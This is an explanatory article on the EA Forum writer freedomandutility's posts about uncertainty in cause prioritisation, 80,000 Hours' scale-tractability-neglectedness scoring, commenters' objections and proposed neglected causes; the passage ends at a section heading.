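# freedomandutility's EA Forum posts on cause prioritisation, reform of effective altruism and AI governance

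## The writer and how effective altruism ranks problems

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its main discussion site is the EA Forum, where readers' upvotes and downvotes give each post and comment a score called karma. The pseudonymous writer freedomandutility is known there for short posts that make one claim or proposal and leave most of the testing to commenters. In the best known, *EAs underestimate uncertainty in cause prioritisation* (2022), the writer argues that effective altruists are too sure which problems matter most. Other posts propose neglected causes and changes to the movement's institutions, or take positions on AI risk and policy.

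The Forum profile of freedomandutility lists one interest, bioethics. One undated version shows 5,151 karma and 509 comments. Another undated version, evidently earlier because its counts are lower, shows 4,162 karma and 417 comments. The earlier version also has a two-sentence bio, absent from the later one, which describes the writer's ethics as "closest to asymmetric, person-affecting prioritarianism", a combination of three separate ideas.

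Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off the person who receives it. A utilitarian adds up everyone's wellbeing regardless of who has it, but a prioritarian might first take the square root of each person's wellbeing, so that gains to worse-off people count for more. Raising someone from 10 to 20 then adds about 1.3 to the total, while raising someone from 80 to 90 adds about 0.5.

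"Person-affecting" means that an outcome can only be better if it is better for somebody who exists or will exist anyway. Curing a child of malaria meets that condition, but creating an extra happy person does not, because nobody would have missed out if that person had never been born. The asymmetry makes an exception for misery by holding that creating a person whose life would be mostly suffering is bad, even though creating a happy person is not good. Many people find both claims obvious, but philosophers have struggled to find one principle that implies both.

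In the bio, freedomandutility also gives a reason for doubting longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The writer puts the expected value of the future lower than longtermists do "because of potential bad futures". Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a flourishing future is worth +100 and has a 70% chance, and a future of mass suffering is worth −100 and has a 30% chance. The expected value is +40, much less than someone who pictured only the flourishing future would expect. This argument doesn't depend on the asymmetry, so a utilitarian who counts every future person could accept it. If the asymmetry is added, the happy new people in the flourishing future contribute nothing, and the expected value falls to −30. freedomandutility says only that the value is not "as high", so the writer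 probably does not hold the strict version, and "closest to" leaves room for that. Even on the strict version, extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time.

The writer describes their politics as "internationalist libertarian socialism". Roughly, libertarian socialists want workers and communities, rather than private owners, to control the economy, and they distrust using a strong central state to achieve this. "Internationalist" means that solidarity extends across national borders. These politics do not seem to dictate the writer's tactical advice. In one comment, freedomandutility urges advocates of alternative proteins (substitutes for farmed meat) to tell right-wing parties that private business and innovation can solve climate change.

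In other comments, freedomandutility expects global health and development to remain pressing almost permanently. The writer thinks biosecurity and farmed animal welfare will very likely stop looking as pressing as global health within our lifetimes, and that AI safety feasibly could too. Even once everyone is above some poverty line, the writer argues, moving wealth from the globally richest to the globally poorest will still be among the best ways to raise total welfare. A utilitarian can argue this because money does more for people who have little of it, and a prioritarian can add that benefits to the worse off matter more.

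### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists use the term "cause areas" for broad groups of problems, such as global health, farmed animal welfare, biosecurity and AI safety, that each contain many possible projects. Cause prioritisation means comparing whole areas to decide where more effort would do the most good. This can involve uncomfortable trade-offs. In a thread about animal welfare and global health, freedomandutility defended discussing them openly and gave the example of letting children die of cancer in order to put malaria first.

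The usual tool is the ITN framework, which scores a problem by its importance (or scale), tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, created it. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and publishes a ranked list of pressing world problems, then developed a quantitative version with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* starts from the quantity a donor or job-seeker wants to know, the good done by one extra person or dollar. That is hard to estimate directly, so the organisation splits it into three fractions:

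good done per extra unit of resources = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra unit of resources)

The factors multiply because the intermediate terms cancel. Scale, the first fraction, is how much better the world would be if the problem went away. Cancer causes about 8% of the world's ill health and malaria 2.7%, so cancer is the larger problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that doubling the effort on it would solve. Neglectedness depends on how much effort already goes into the problem. One more researcher is a 10% increase in a field of ten but a negligible increase in a field of a million.

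Because the factors multiply, a very low value for one can cancel high values for the others. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing. It lies behind almost two thirds of global ill health and few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about. Using neglectedness as a factor also assumes that returns diminish because the first people into a field take the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are most likely logarithmic, so each doubling of effort produces about the same amount of progress.

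### The scoring table

An early list in 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* scored causes from 1 to 5 on each factor, relative to the other causes. Global health scored 2 for importance, 5 for tractability and 3 for uncrowdedness, while ending factory farming scored 2, 4 and 4. Scores like these rank causes on each factor but don't show how many times better a 4 is than a 2.

The 2016 and 2017 scores fixed that by using a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points always mean ten times as much. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying numbers, so a reader can add the three scores to get a total. The scale is convenient because the raw quantities vary so widely. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and spending against factory farming at under $100 million, a ratio of more than 1,000. The rubric's main columns are as follows.

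| Points | Scale: cut in extinction risk if solved | Scale: healthy years of life saved each year if solved | Neglectedness: direct spending per year | Solvability: share solved by doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001% | 100 | $100 billion | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | 1,000 | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | 10,000 | $1 billion | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 100,000 | $100 million | 10% |
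| 8 | 0.001% | 1 million | $10 million | 100% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10 million | $1 million | |
| 12 | 0.1% | 100 million | $100,000 or less | |
| 14 | 1% | 1 billion | | |
| 16 | 10% | | | |

80,000 Hours gave solvability its present form when it rewrote its method for prioritising problems. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes the doubling test as making the model "mathematically clean", though the scores are still difficult to assign. The rewrite also restricted neglectedness to money and labour that people commit in order to solve the problem, because counting accidental contributions was impractical.

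Land use reform in large American cities, which would let developers build more housing where people want to live, shows how the scoring works. 80,000 Hours' *Land use reform* estimates that it could raise economic output by about $100 billion. Under the rubric, $100 billion a year is equivalent to a million healthy years of life, so the problem scores 8 for scale. The organisation guesses that people already spend at least $100 million a year pushing for more construction, which gives a score of 6 for neglectedness. The profile's summary describes solvability in words, citing strong established opposition but significant expert support.

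Suppose that doubling the effort would solve 10% of the problem. That is 6 points, so the total is 8 + 6 + 6 = 20. Working out the benefit per extra worker gives the same answer. Doubling the effort means another $100 million a year, or about 1,000 more full-time workers on the rubric's staffing column. They would secure 10% of a million healthy years, which is 100,000, or 100 for each extra worker. 80,000 Hours' conversion table gives the same figure for a total of 20. If doubling the effort solved only 1%, the total would fall to 18 and each extra worker would save ten healthy years. In general, the columns imply that an extra worker on a problem with total score T saves 10^(T/2 − 8) healthy years annually.

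Thomas Kwa, commenting on freedomandutility's 2022 essay, compared the published scores for land use reform with those for biosecurity, the prevention of pandemics and biological attacks. Biosecurity scored 6 points higher on scale, which made it a thousand times larger as a problem. Land use reform scored 3 points higher on neglectedness and solvability combined, so biosecurity's overall lead was 3 points, or a factor of about 30.

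The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring areas was much wider. According to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the 2016 scores covered ten areas and rated AI risk, the highest, over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest.

### How far to trust the scores

80,000 Hours asked readers to take the example scores "with a big pinch of salt". Some dated from 2016, and the organisation thought that "some of them could easily be wrong by a couple of points" and that the whole set might be too spread out. Two points on this scale is a factor of ten. If the warning applies to each of the three factor scores and the errors are independent, the total will typically be off by about three and a half points, a factor of more than 50.

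80,000 Hours allows for some of this when it reads the totals. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking when two problems differ by 4 points or more, but treats a gap of 3 or less as closer to a tie, even though 3 points represents an apparent thirtyfold advantage. It also does not believe the largest differences its method produces, of around 10,000 times, because an enormous score may be a mistake and work that looks unimportant now can turn out useful in ways nobody foresaw.

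Adding up scores can also introduce bias when the inputs are uncertain. *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* argues that this bias can grow with the uncertainty, and that correlations between the factors can distort the total by an amount with no general upper limit. Suppose a problem has an even chance of scoring 4 or 12 for scale. The average score is 8, which stands for a million healthy years of life per year. But scores of 4 and 12 stand for 10,000 and 100 million, which average about 50 million, and that deserves a score of more than 11. Anyone who enters a middling best guess will therefore underrate problems that have some chance of being huge.

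A problem's ranking also depends on how people define it. "Combating malaria" will rank above "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health, and 80,000 Hours concedes that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently.

Values also affect the rankings, mostly through scale. The rubric equates a 1% cut in extinction risk with a billion healthy years of life saved annually. 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and says it takes a longtermist perspective on them in practice. To someone with the ethics in freedomandutility's bio, this rate seems to give too much weight to the future. Valuing the future at a tenth of the rubric's rate takes 2 points off every problem whose score depends on extinction risk. Valuing it at a hundredth takes off 4 points, which is the gap between scores that 80,000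 Hours requires before it trusts a ranking. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about pandemics and malaria and still rank them differently.

The scores were only part of the basis for the ranking. In *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, OmariZi asked why AI ranked above factory farming when the two had such similar verbal ratings. The reply on behalf of 80,000 Hours was that the ranking is partly "an overall judgement call", and that the organisation put the scale of the AI problem at 100 to 1,000 times that of factory farming, mainly because of its possible effects on the very long run. That is a difference of 4 to 6 points on scale alone, the factor most exposed to disagreement about values.

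80,000 Hours' priorities have moved from global poverty to factory farming and then to future generations, according to its *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*. Its present list puts risks from AI first, and 80,000 Hours says it is "pretty sure" that the exact order is wrong in at least some ways.

### The 2022 criticism contest

The essay on uncertainty appeared while the movement was offering $100,000 in prizes for critical work on the theory or practice of effective altruism (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022, *Announcing a contest*). Lizka Vaintrob worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the Forum, Fin Moorhouse at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Joshua Teperowski Monrad at Effective Giving. The money came from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022.

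Winners would receive $20,000, runners-up $5,000 and honourable mentions $1,000, with a possible further $100,000 for anything likely to change the movement's course significantly. The judges would ask how far a piece had changed their minds about something important. The organisers wanted entries that engaged with specific texts or decisions, took account of existing replies and, where possible, recommended a realistic action. They thought good criticism was scarce. Vaintrob and colleagues worried that the movement would become deferential as it grew, and noted that many of its ideas, especially longtermist ones, were new and little tested.

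Authors could enter by adding the contest's tag to a Forum post before the 1 September deadline. freedomandutility published the essay on 23 August, but neither the text nor the comments mention the contest, so it is unclear whether the essay was an entry. The organisers received 341 submissions and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them. The essay was not among the winners.

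## The 2022 essay on uncertainty in cause prioritisation

freedomandutility's essay describes a gap between how uncertain 80,000 Hours says it is about its ranking of causes and how effective altruists choose their careers. Many inputs to the ranking are subjective probabilities, and freedomandutility expects that 80,000 Hours' own staff would agree very little if they each estimated these probabilities separately. The essay argues that inputs that vary so much, and leave so much room for irrationality, can only produce an imprecise ranking. It concludes that committed effective altruists should work on a wider range of causes instead of crowding into a few at the top.

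freedomandutility also suggests why people miss this. Many join the movement through "randomista" development, the part of anti-poverty work that relies on randomised trials. A donor can compare two ways of preventing malaria with good data, and a newcomer may assume that the comparison between malaria and pandemics has the same kind of support. It doesn't.

### A hundred timelines

freedomandutility asks readers to imagine 100 timelines in which effective altruism emerged and guess how consistent its priorities would be across them, to show how much of the ranking might be accidental. Priorities could vary because of founder effects, since a cause with a strong advocate in the movement's early years has probably grown larger than it should be. They could also vary with geography. 69% of effective altruists lived in the United States, Britain, Germany, Australia or Canada, which may leave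 the movement with blind spots. Men and women in the movement also stated different priorities, and freedomandutility would expect a smaller difference if prioritisation were more rational. In the comments, freedomandutility guessed that a movement with more Hindu or Buddhist influence would care more about animals.

Thomas Kwa liked the exercise but drew a different lesson from it. He thought that in many of the timelines the movement would fail to take AI risk seriously, which he counted as a big loss, and that a successful movement should be able to overcome some founder effects by reasoning well. His reply shows a limit of the thought experiment. If the rankings differ across timelines, most must be wrong somewhere, but ours could still be one of the better ones. Some of the variation would also come from values. A movement with Buddhist roots might spend more on animals without being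 wrong about any fact.

The gender gap in cause priorities looks fairly small in recent data. In the movement's 2024 survey, women and non-binary respondents gave climate change and mental health higher priority than men did. But when respondents divided resources between broad groups of causes, being a man was associated with only a marginally larger share for longtermist work. Engagement with the movement mattered much more. A mostly female movement would probably have somewhat different priorities, though these figures don't suggest very different ones. The figures may understate the effect, because people whose priorities are furthest from the movement's may never join it or answer its surveys.

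### What people were working on

The claim that careers were too concentrated rested on little evidence about careers. The 2020 EA Survey asked engaged members what they thought important but not what they worked on, so freedomandutility relied on a reading of attendees' profiles in Swapcard, the networking app for the 2022 EA Global conference in London. Most attendees seemed to focus on movement building, randomista development, animal welfare or biosecurity. The writer acknowledged that people who work on AI may be less likely to live in Britain and attend.

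80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) gives older but better figures, based on the 2019 EA Survey. Respondents could name several causes, so 80,000 Hours rescaled the answers to add up to 100%. Among the most engaged respondents, AI had 18%, movement building 15%, rationality 12%, animal welfare 10%, global poverty 6% and biosecurity 4%. No cause reached 20%. Global poverty and biosecurity, which both stood out in the London profiles, had 10% combined. Funding was split quite differently, with 44% going to global health and 10% to AI.

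These numbers suggest that, at least as of 2019, the movement was not concentrated in a handful of causes. They better support the narrower complaint that less popular causes get too few resources. At a 2020 meeting of leading figures in the movement, the median respondent wanted 10% of resources to go to "broad" longtermist work, such as improving how institutions make decisions. 80,000 Hours estimated that such work was getting about 1%, and called that estimate generous. When a commenter asked which causes were missing, freedomandutility said that none was being ignored entirely but that less popular ones needed more people. The first example given was democracy and institutional decision-making, followed by climate change and supervolcanoes.

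### What errors of two points do to a ranking

80,000 Hours had warned that some of its scores could easily be wrong by a couple of points. freedomandutility took this literally and inferred that factory farming could easily be on a par with AI risk, and land use reform more pressing than biosecurity. In a simple model, suppose two causes are two points apart and each total score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two points. The error in the gap then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, and the lower-scoring cause is truly better about 24% of the time. For land use reform and biosecurity, which were three points apart, the figure is 14%, or 27% if each of the three factor scores, rather than the total, had a two-point error.

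So reversals would be common, and freedomandutility is right that a reader shouldn't rely on the exact order. But the higher-scoring cause is still the better choice for someone who has to pick one. Two points on this scale mean a factor of ten, and equal uncertainty about the two causes raises both expected values in the same proportion, so the higher-scoring cause would still be expected to do ten times as much good.

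Unequal uncertainty can change which cause is better in expectation. Suppose the higher score is exact while the lower one keeps its two-point error. On a logarithmic scale, upward errors raise the average more than downward errors lower it, so the average value of the lower-scoring cause is about 14 times its middle value. That makes it about 1.4 times as good in expectation as the cause ranked above it. The decision therefore depends on which causes are more uncertain than others, which the essay doesn't discuss.

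Kwa's main objection was similar. He pointed out that people sometimes have to assign a probability without any empirical evidence. To show that 80,000 Hours was overconfident, he argued, freedomandutility would have to show a bias in that direction, not just that the method leaves room for irrationality. Kwa said the bias against long shots that comes from entering single best guesses would count, but he did not know whether 80,000 Hours' scores had it.

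freedomandutility doubted that the direction of the bias mattered. In the writer's view, 80,000 Hours had ranked causes by point estimates, the confidence intervals around those estimates should be very wide, and many of them presumably overlap. A better model might therefore put different causes at the top. Kwa agreed with that conclusion, but he thought the essay's summary went further and told readers to be less confident than any model that relies on belief. Such a rule has no stopping point. Suppose a person trusts a model 80% and gives the other 20% to things being different in some random way. Somebody else can apply the same discount to the result, and so on. After ten rounds the original model keeps only 11% of the weight, and eventually every possibility looks equally likely.

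In their last reply, the writer withdrew from that position, or clarified that they had never intended it. They said that readers should pay more attention to the wide intervals already in 80,000 Hours' model, and use wide intervals in their own. This claim is more modest than the summary's and seems correct, but it gives little support to the career advice, because a person can accept wide intervals and still choose the cause with the highest expected value. Vasco Grilo made roughly this point when he wrote that one should still maximise expected value, and decide when to stop deliberating on the basis of "resilience, not certainty". An estimate is resilient if further investigation is unlikely to change it much.

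### From an uncertain ranking to a spread of careers

Three commenters said that the recommendation to spread out did not follow. calebp asked why more uncertainty should lead to more diversity, as freedomandutility seemed to assume. Joseph Bloom imagined a community that gives cause Y a 99% chance of being the most important and cause X a 1% chance, so everybody works on Y. If the probabilities move to 95% and 5%, everybody still works on Y, because each person makes a single choice. Uniform careers therefore don't show that people are too certain. Bloom added that even a central planner would have no obvious reason to send exactly 1% of people to X.

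Charlotte considered two possible missing premises. The first is risk aversion about making a difference, meaning a preference for the movement doing some good in most possible worlds over its doing the most good on average. She thought there were good arguments against that preference. The second is that the movement may change its mind in two or ten years, when it would be useful to have people already working in the newly favoured cause. But people who are more uncertain now may be just as uncertain later. If research could settle the question, she argued, that is a reason for more people to research cause prioritisation.

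Karthik Tadepalli agreed with the essay and gave a numerical example. Suppose the best guess is that there is a 30% chance people should work on AI, a 20% chance each for biosecurity, animal welfare and global development, and a 10% chance for something else. He said that, leaving personal fit aside, careers would ideally be split in the same proportions, but if each person chose the best option, everyone would go into AI.

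Whether he was right about the ideal distribution depends on how fast returns diminish. Suppose that exactly one of the five causes is right, that work on the others achieves nothing, and that a planner wants to divide people among the causes to do the most expected good. If returns are linear, so that the thousandth person achieves as much as the first, everyone should go into AI. If returns are logarithmic, an extra person's expected contribution is proportional to the cause's probability divided by the share of people already working on it. The planner does best when this contribution is the same for every cause, which makes the shares equal to the probabilities. If the good done grows with the square root of the number of people, the shares should be proportional to the squares of the probabilities.

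| | AI | Biosecurity | Animal welfare | Global development | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being the right cause | 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Best split, linear returns | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best split, logarithmic returns | 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Best split, square-root returns | 41% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 5% |

This is only an illustration, and it assumes diminishing returns, which the essay does not. With that assumption, Tadepalli's conclusion holds for one curve, and something similar holds for others. With square-root returns, sending everyone into AI achieves about 64% of what the best split achieves, while an equal five-way split achieves about 95%, so putting everyone into one cause loses far more than getting the proportions slightly wrong. Bloom's doubt about the 1% is also fair, because square-root returns would send only one person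 in 10,000 to cause X in his example.

The illustration still makes spreading out look better than it may be, because it treats effective altruists as the only people in each field. Returns diminish with everybody's work. If each of the five causes already has 1,000 workers and returns are logarithmic, half of 2,000 new effective altruists should go into AI, a sixth into each of the next three causes and none into the fifth. If each cause already had 10,000 workers, all 2,000 should go into AI, because they would be too few to bring its returns down to those of the other causes. How much a movement should diversify therefore depends on its size compared with the fields it enters. This strengthens the case for working on supervolcanoes, where a few extra people could make a large proportional difference, much more than the case for working on climate change.

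80,000 Hours itself gives diminishing returns as a reason for its readers to spread out across problems, along with the value of exploring a new problem and reporting back to others. It wants most of its audience to work on its top problems, but doesn't want everyone to work on the top one or two.

### Personal fit

Tadepalli thought that, even without a planner, careers stay spread out mainly because people are good at different things. He warned that this might fail, because a movement that mostly attracts programmers will send too many people into AI whatever the probabilities are. In reply to Bloom, freedomandutility recommended that people spend more time thinking about causes for themselves and give more weight to personal fit when they choose careers.

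This may be the best practical use of the essay's point about uncertainty, and it doesn't depend on diminishing returns. When scores contain a lot of error, a large gap is partly luck, so readers should shrink it. If the true scores of causes vary as much as the errors do, the best estimate of a two-point gap is one point, and an apparent tenfold advantage becomes about threefold. Someone who would be five times as productive in the lower-ranked cause should then choose it, even though the published scores favoured the other. 80,000 Hours thinks a person may have 100 times the impact in an opportunity that fits them better, so a fivefold difference is plausible.

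Bloom doubted that uncertainty was wide enough for fit to decide between all causes. He thought that existential risks were so much larger in scale than other problems that the intervals did not overlap, even on a near-term view. freedomandutility conceded this for anyone who accepts that a lost future would be an astronomical waste, but not for people who reject longtermism. freedomandutility also argued that the intervals for different existential risks probably overlap, so it would be a mistake for everyone to work on AI safety and engineered pandemics while nobody worked on nuclear war or supervolcanoes.

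### Weak evidence from philosophy

Three years later, the chief executive of the research organisation Rethink Priorities made a fuller case for the same kind of doubt in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (Davis, 2025). Davis argues that the rankings are weak more because of the philosophy behind them than because of missing measurements. Comparing malaria nets with pandemic prevention requires a view on how to value future people and how to act on small probabilities, and almost every argument on such questions has a counterargument.

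One of Davis's examples is a table from a 2013 thesis by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, which tests five views about the value of creating people against 12 cases. The strict asymmetric view, which is related to the ethics in freedomandutility's bio, faces clear problems in eight cases, while the view Beckstead favoured faces them in one. Beckstead himself noted that a different set of cases could have given a different result. Davis is more troubled that every view has implausible implications, so readers still have to decide how much each implication counts. He compares this with a long scientific dispute between ten theories that no experiment is likely to settle. He thinks an outsider should give no theory a probability much above 10%.

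Davis then shows that even numerical beliefs may not determine what a person should do. He used a Rethink Priorities tool that models moral uncertainty as a parliament, in which each ethical theory has seats in proportion to its probability. The tool has several methods for combining the theories' preferences. With the same beliefs and facts, some methods gave at least 75% of the money to global health, others gave that much to animal welfare, and others to preventing global catastrophes. In the Borda method, options receive points according to their rank under each theory, and adding a tenth project to the list substantially changed the result.

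This partly meets Kwa's demand of freedomandutility, because it identifies a particular source of fragility and shows how much that source can change the answer. It also bears on Grilo's advice to maximise expected value. The nearest equivalent for moral uncertainty multiplies the value that each theory assigns to an action by the theory's probability, and adds the results. Davis points out that exaggerated versions of a theory can then dominate the total. If someone gives a theory a 10% chance, and gives a 0.1% chance to a version that multiplies all its stakes by 100,000, the exaggerated version gets 1,000 times the weight of the original. Anyone using this method needs a principled way to exclude such versions, and Davis doubts that the evidence for any one method is strong.

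However, he goes little further than the 2022 essay did in saying how people should respond to the uncertainty. He takes it as a reason to diversify but says that justifying this at length is "beyond the scope" of the piece. His results do suggest a justification that the essay lacked. Someone who is unsure which method to use, and divides their resources between the methods' recommendations, will probably not favour any one cause strongly. But dividing resources this way is itself a method for handling uncertainty, and a critic could ask for the evidence behind it.

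### Rankings and opinions since 2022

80,000 Hours, whose scores prompted the essay, has become more explicit about its doubts. Its *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) moved climate change down from the most pressing problems to a category alongside global health. It also said of the ranking, "we're confident that we don't have it right".

The list has meanwhile become more focused on AI. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) added the use of AI to seize power near the top and replaced the separate categories with a more unified ranking. The current list puts AI systems that escape human control first, then AI-enabled power grabs, then pandemics. A group of emerging issues follows, most related to AI, such as the moral status of digital minds. Great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering,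 global health and climate change rank below these.

The 2025 revision also removed global priorities research from the list. 80,000 Hours said that it still valued the work but found it hard to rank a way of choosing problems against the problems themselves. Bloom had cited that entry in 2022 as evidence that the organisation took its uncertainty seriously. 80,000 Hours' decision in April 2025 to stop actively investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI matters more for the essay's argument. The organisation expects its views on those problems to go out of date, so errors in the lower part of the ranking will probably grow, and it will be less likely to notice if one of those problems deserves to move up.

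80,000 Hours has also said which of its beliefs most affect its ranking of problems. Without its views on transformative AI, existential risk, future generations and uncertain projects, factory farming and global health would rise. If it also gave no weight to animals, global health might come first. But if it cared only about people alive today and still expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) as soon as 2030, AI and biological risks would plausibly stay at the top. That supports Bloom's side of his exchange with freedomandutility, provided that AGI arrives soon.

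Opinion in the movement is more evenly divided than the list is. Jamie E and Moss (2024) reported in *EA Survey* that global poverty and AI risk had the highest ratings in the 2022 survey, with biosecurity close behind. By 2024 animal welfare had joined the leading group. About 70% of respondents that year called AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about the same proportion said so of global health and poverty. On average, respondents gave about 37% of resources to near-term work for humans, 35% to longtermist work and 24% to near-term work for animals. Highly engaged respondents gave 39% to longtermist work and 30% to near-term work for humans, while less engaged respondents gave 30% and 46%.

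These answers measure what people think the movement should fund, so they can't establish whether its members' careers are too concentrated. They also don't show opinion moving towards the less popular causes that freedomandutility wanted more people to take up. Support for nuclear security and climate change has fallen since 2020, and in 2024 climate change received its lowest average rating on record.

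## Proposals for new causes and for reforming institutions

In *EA cause areas are just areas where great interventions should be easier to find*, freedomandutility (2021) complained that some effective altruists were "thinking in the wrong direction" by valuing a project because it belonged to a major cause area. Many global health projects achieve little, and an unfashionable area may contain an excellent one. freedomandutility partly blamed the ITN framework, because people tend to switch between comparing problems and comparing projects as they move from one factor to the next.

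freedomandutility suggested two overlooked projects, both cheap ways to make an existing movement more effective. One was a campaign for the United States to recognise Palestine, which would give pro-Palestinian activism a concrete goal. The other was to find the ethnic groups at greatest risk of genocide and direct some of the funding for Western anti-racism movements towards them.

Jackson Wagner objected that the Israeli-Palestinian conflict is the opposite of neglected, with hundreds of activist groups and plenty of funding on both sides. freedomandutility answered that making work on a cause more efficient does more good when more money is already going into that work, provided the work does good overall. If a field spends $1 billion a year and a $1 million campaign makes that spending 1% more effective, the gain is worth about as much as another $10 million of spending, ten times what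 the $1 million would have bought directly. In a $10 billion field, the same 1% would be worth $100 million.

This shows that efficiency work can beat direct work in the same field, and by more as the field grows, but not that large fields are better places to work than small ones. If returns are logarithmic, as 80,000 Hours thinks most likely, and the two problems are equally large and solvable, an extra $100 million in the larger field achieves only as much as an extra $10 million in the smaller one. The 1% improvement is then worth the same in both fields, and would probably cost more to make in the larger one.

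Matt Lerner asked whether such projects could compete with the top charities of GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of their cost-effectiveness. freedomandutility thought they could, because the campaigns would be cheap and would slightly improve the use of very large resources, but gave no figures. In the $1 billion example, the campaign beats a GiveWell charity only if the field's ordinary spending does more than a tenth as much good per dollar as the charity does. Nobody in the thread estimated that ratio for either example. Lerner was sympathetic to the general idea but remained sceptical of both examples.

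Better support came from jackva, who said that Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, used much the same reasoning in its climate recommendations. It looks for groups that can direct the enormous sums society already spends on climate to their most productive uses, and it expected those groups to become more cost-effective if Joe Biden's election increased that spending. So at least one grant recommender was already using the principle in 2021, in a field where it could name the groups that would redirect the money.

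Aaron Gertler wrote that some areas deserve to be ignored, but that effective altruists have left out many others only because nobody has looked hard at them. He guessed that the movement had about 150 full-time researchers, who already had more open questions than they could handle within the established areas. A proposal's absence from the usual list is therefore weak evidence against it. Gertler thought a promising idea first needed a basic case good enough to justify spending $10,000 to $50,000 on investigating it.

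### Thirty candidate causes

Seventeen months later, *List of cause areas that EA should potentially prioritise more* (freedomandutility, 2022) named thirty areas that an effective altruism movement in another timeline might have favoured. Most entries are a line or two long, and they fall roughly into seven groups.

| Group | Causes |
|---|---|
| Health | Antimicrobial resistance; general medical research; low-cost innovation; digital health; depression and mental health services; palliative care and painkillers; disease eradication; vaccine hesitancy |
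| Politics | Better democratic processes; public opinion on trade, immigration and aid; representation for children, for animals and for foreigners |
| Economics and development | Policy work in poorer countries; lower prices for poorer countries; positional goods; a global minimum wealth tax; land value tax |
| Knowledge and education | Metascience (improving how science works); school curricula; the credential arms race; intellectual property |
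| Mistreatment and isolation | Child sexual abuse; torture of detainees; treatment of prisoners; loneliness |
| Long-term risks | Space governance; supervolcanoes |
| Growing the movement | India; the least populous countries |

The case for eradicating a disease depends on how many years of benefits one counts. The last few cases are expensive to prevent, so a charity that counts only this year's benefits will stop before the disease is eradicated. Suppose 1,000 cases a year remain and eliminating them would cost $1 billion. That is $1 million per case prevented over one year, but $10,000 per case over a century.

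Five entries, including palliative care and the torture of detainees, have the note "particularly under prioritarianism", which is the view closest to the writer's own. Work on these causes would help some of the worst-off people.

Positional goods are things people value because others have less of them, such as a more exclusive address. If everyone spends more on them, nobody moves up, and the money is largely wasted. freedomandutility proposed studying which industries mostly sell such goods and then suppressing those industries. In the entry on the least populous countries, freedomandutility argued that a small group that influenced one of their governments might also influence international bodies. Tuvalu, for example, has about 10,000 people and the same single vote in the United Nations General Assembly as India.

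Stephen Clare asked what should get less priority. freedomandutility named community building at elite Western universities, general research on global priorities and longtermist philosophy, and alternative proteins, or alternatively suggested a broad shift away from all current priorities. Giving less priority to general research fits poorly with the August essay because, as Charlotte had pointed out there, an uncertain ranking can be a reason for more such research.

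Henry Howard thought that most of the thirty causes looked intractable and that many already had plenty of people working on them, whereas bed nets and vitamin A were proven solutions to neglected problems. In reply, freedomandutility granted that equally certain evidence would be hard to get, and that child sexual abuse, torture and vaccine hesitancy were probably not neglected, but argued that effective altruists already backed pandemic preparedness and AI safety without that kind of proof because the expected value seemed high. This is a fair answer to a demand for trials, but it doesn't address the objection that the causes are intractable. The list includes no estimates of how much progress extra effort would produce on any of them.

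One commenter, Jason, did supply evidence on antidepressants. He pointed out that companies had run very expensive trials of new drugs, including for treatment-resistant depression, and that the drugs had generally disappointed at the final stage. He argued that the area was not particularly neglected, since a successful drug would earn a fortune in rich countries. He doubted that current antidepressants, used alone, worked better than those of decades ago, although they were safer. He thought it was easier to make the case for expanding access to mental health care in poor countries. freedomandutility replied, "Good point, this makes sense."

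freedomandutility applied a similar test elsewhere in the thread when asked why effective altruists paid so little attention to ageing, saying that charity should generally avoid problems that companies have a strong incentive to solve. The writer gave the same reason for donating less to alternative proteins. Under that rule, new antidepressants, which Jason objected to, would not have been on the list. freedomandutility also argued, more contentiously, that longer lives would slow moral progress by slowing the replacement of one generation by the next, which makes extending life less valuable though not bad overall. Brian E Adams called it morally demented to discount people's lives because of their opinions.

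Some of the thirty appear to have become more prominent since. In an undated comment giving one observer's impressions of how the movement had changed, freedomandutility wrote that metascience and innovation policy had become a priority, that people took broad economic growth more seriously alongside randomised trials, and that the movement engaged more with politics. The comment also mentions the movement's adoption of ideas from progress studies, a field that investigates the causes of scientific and economic advance. That is a more likely cause of the change than the list, which had 38 karma.

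### Spreading power

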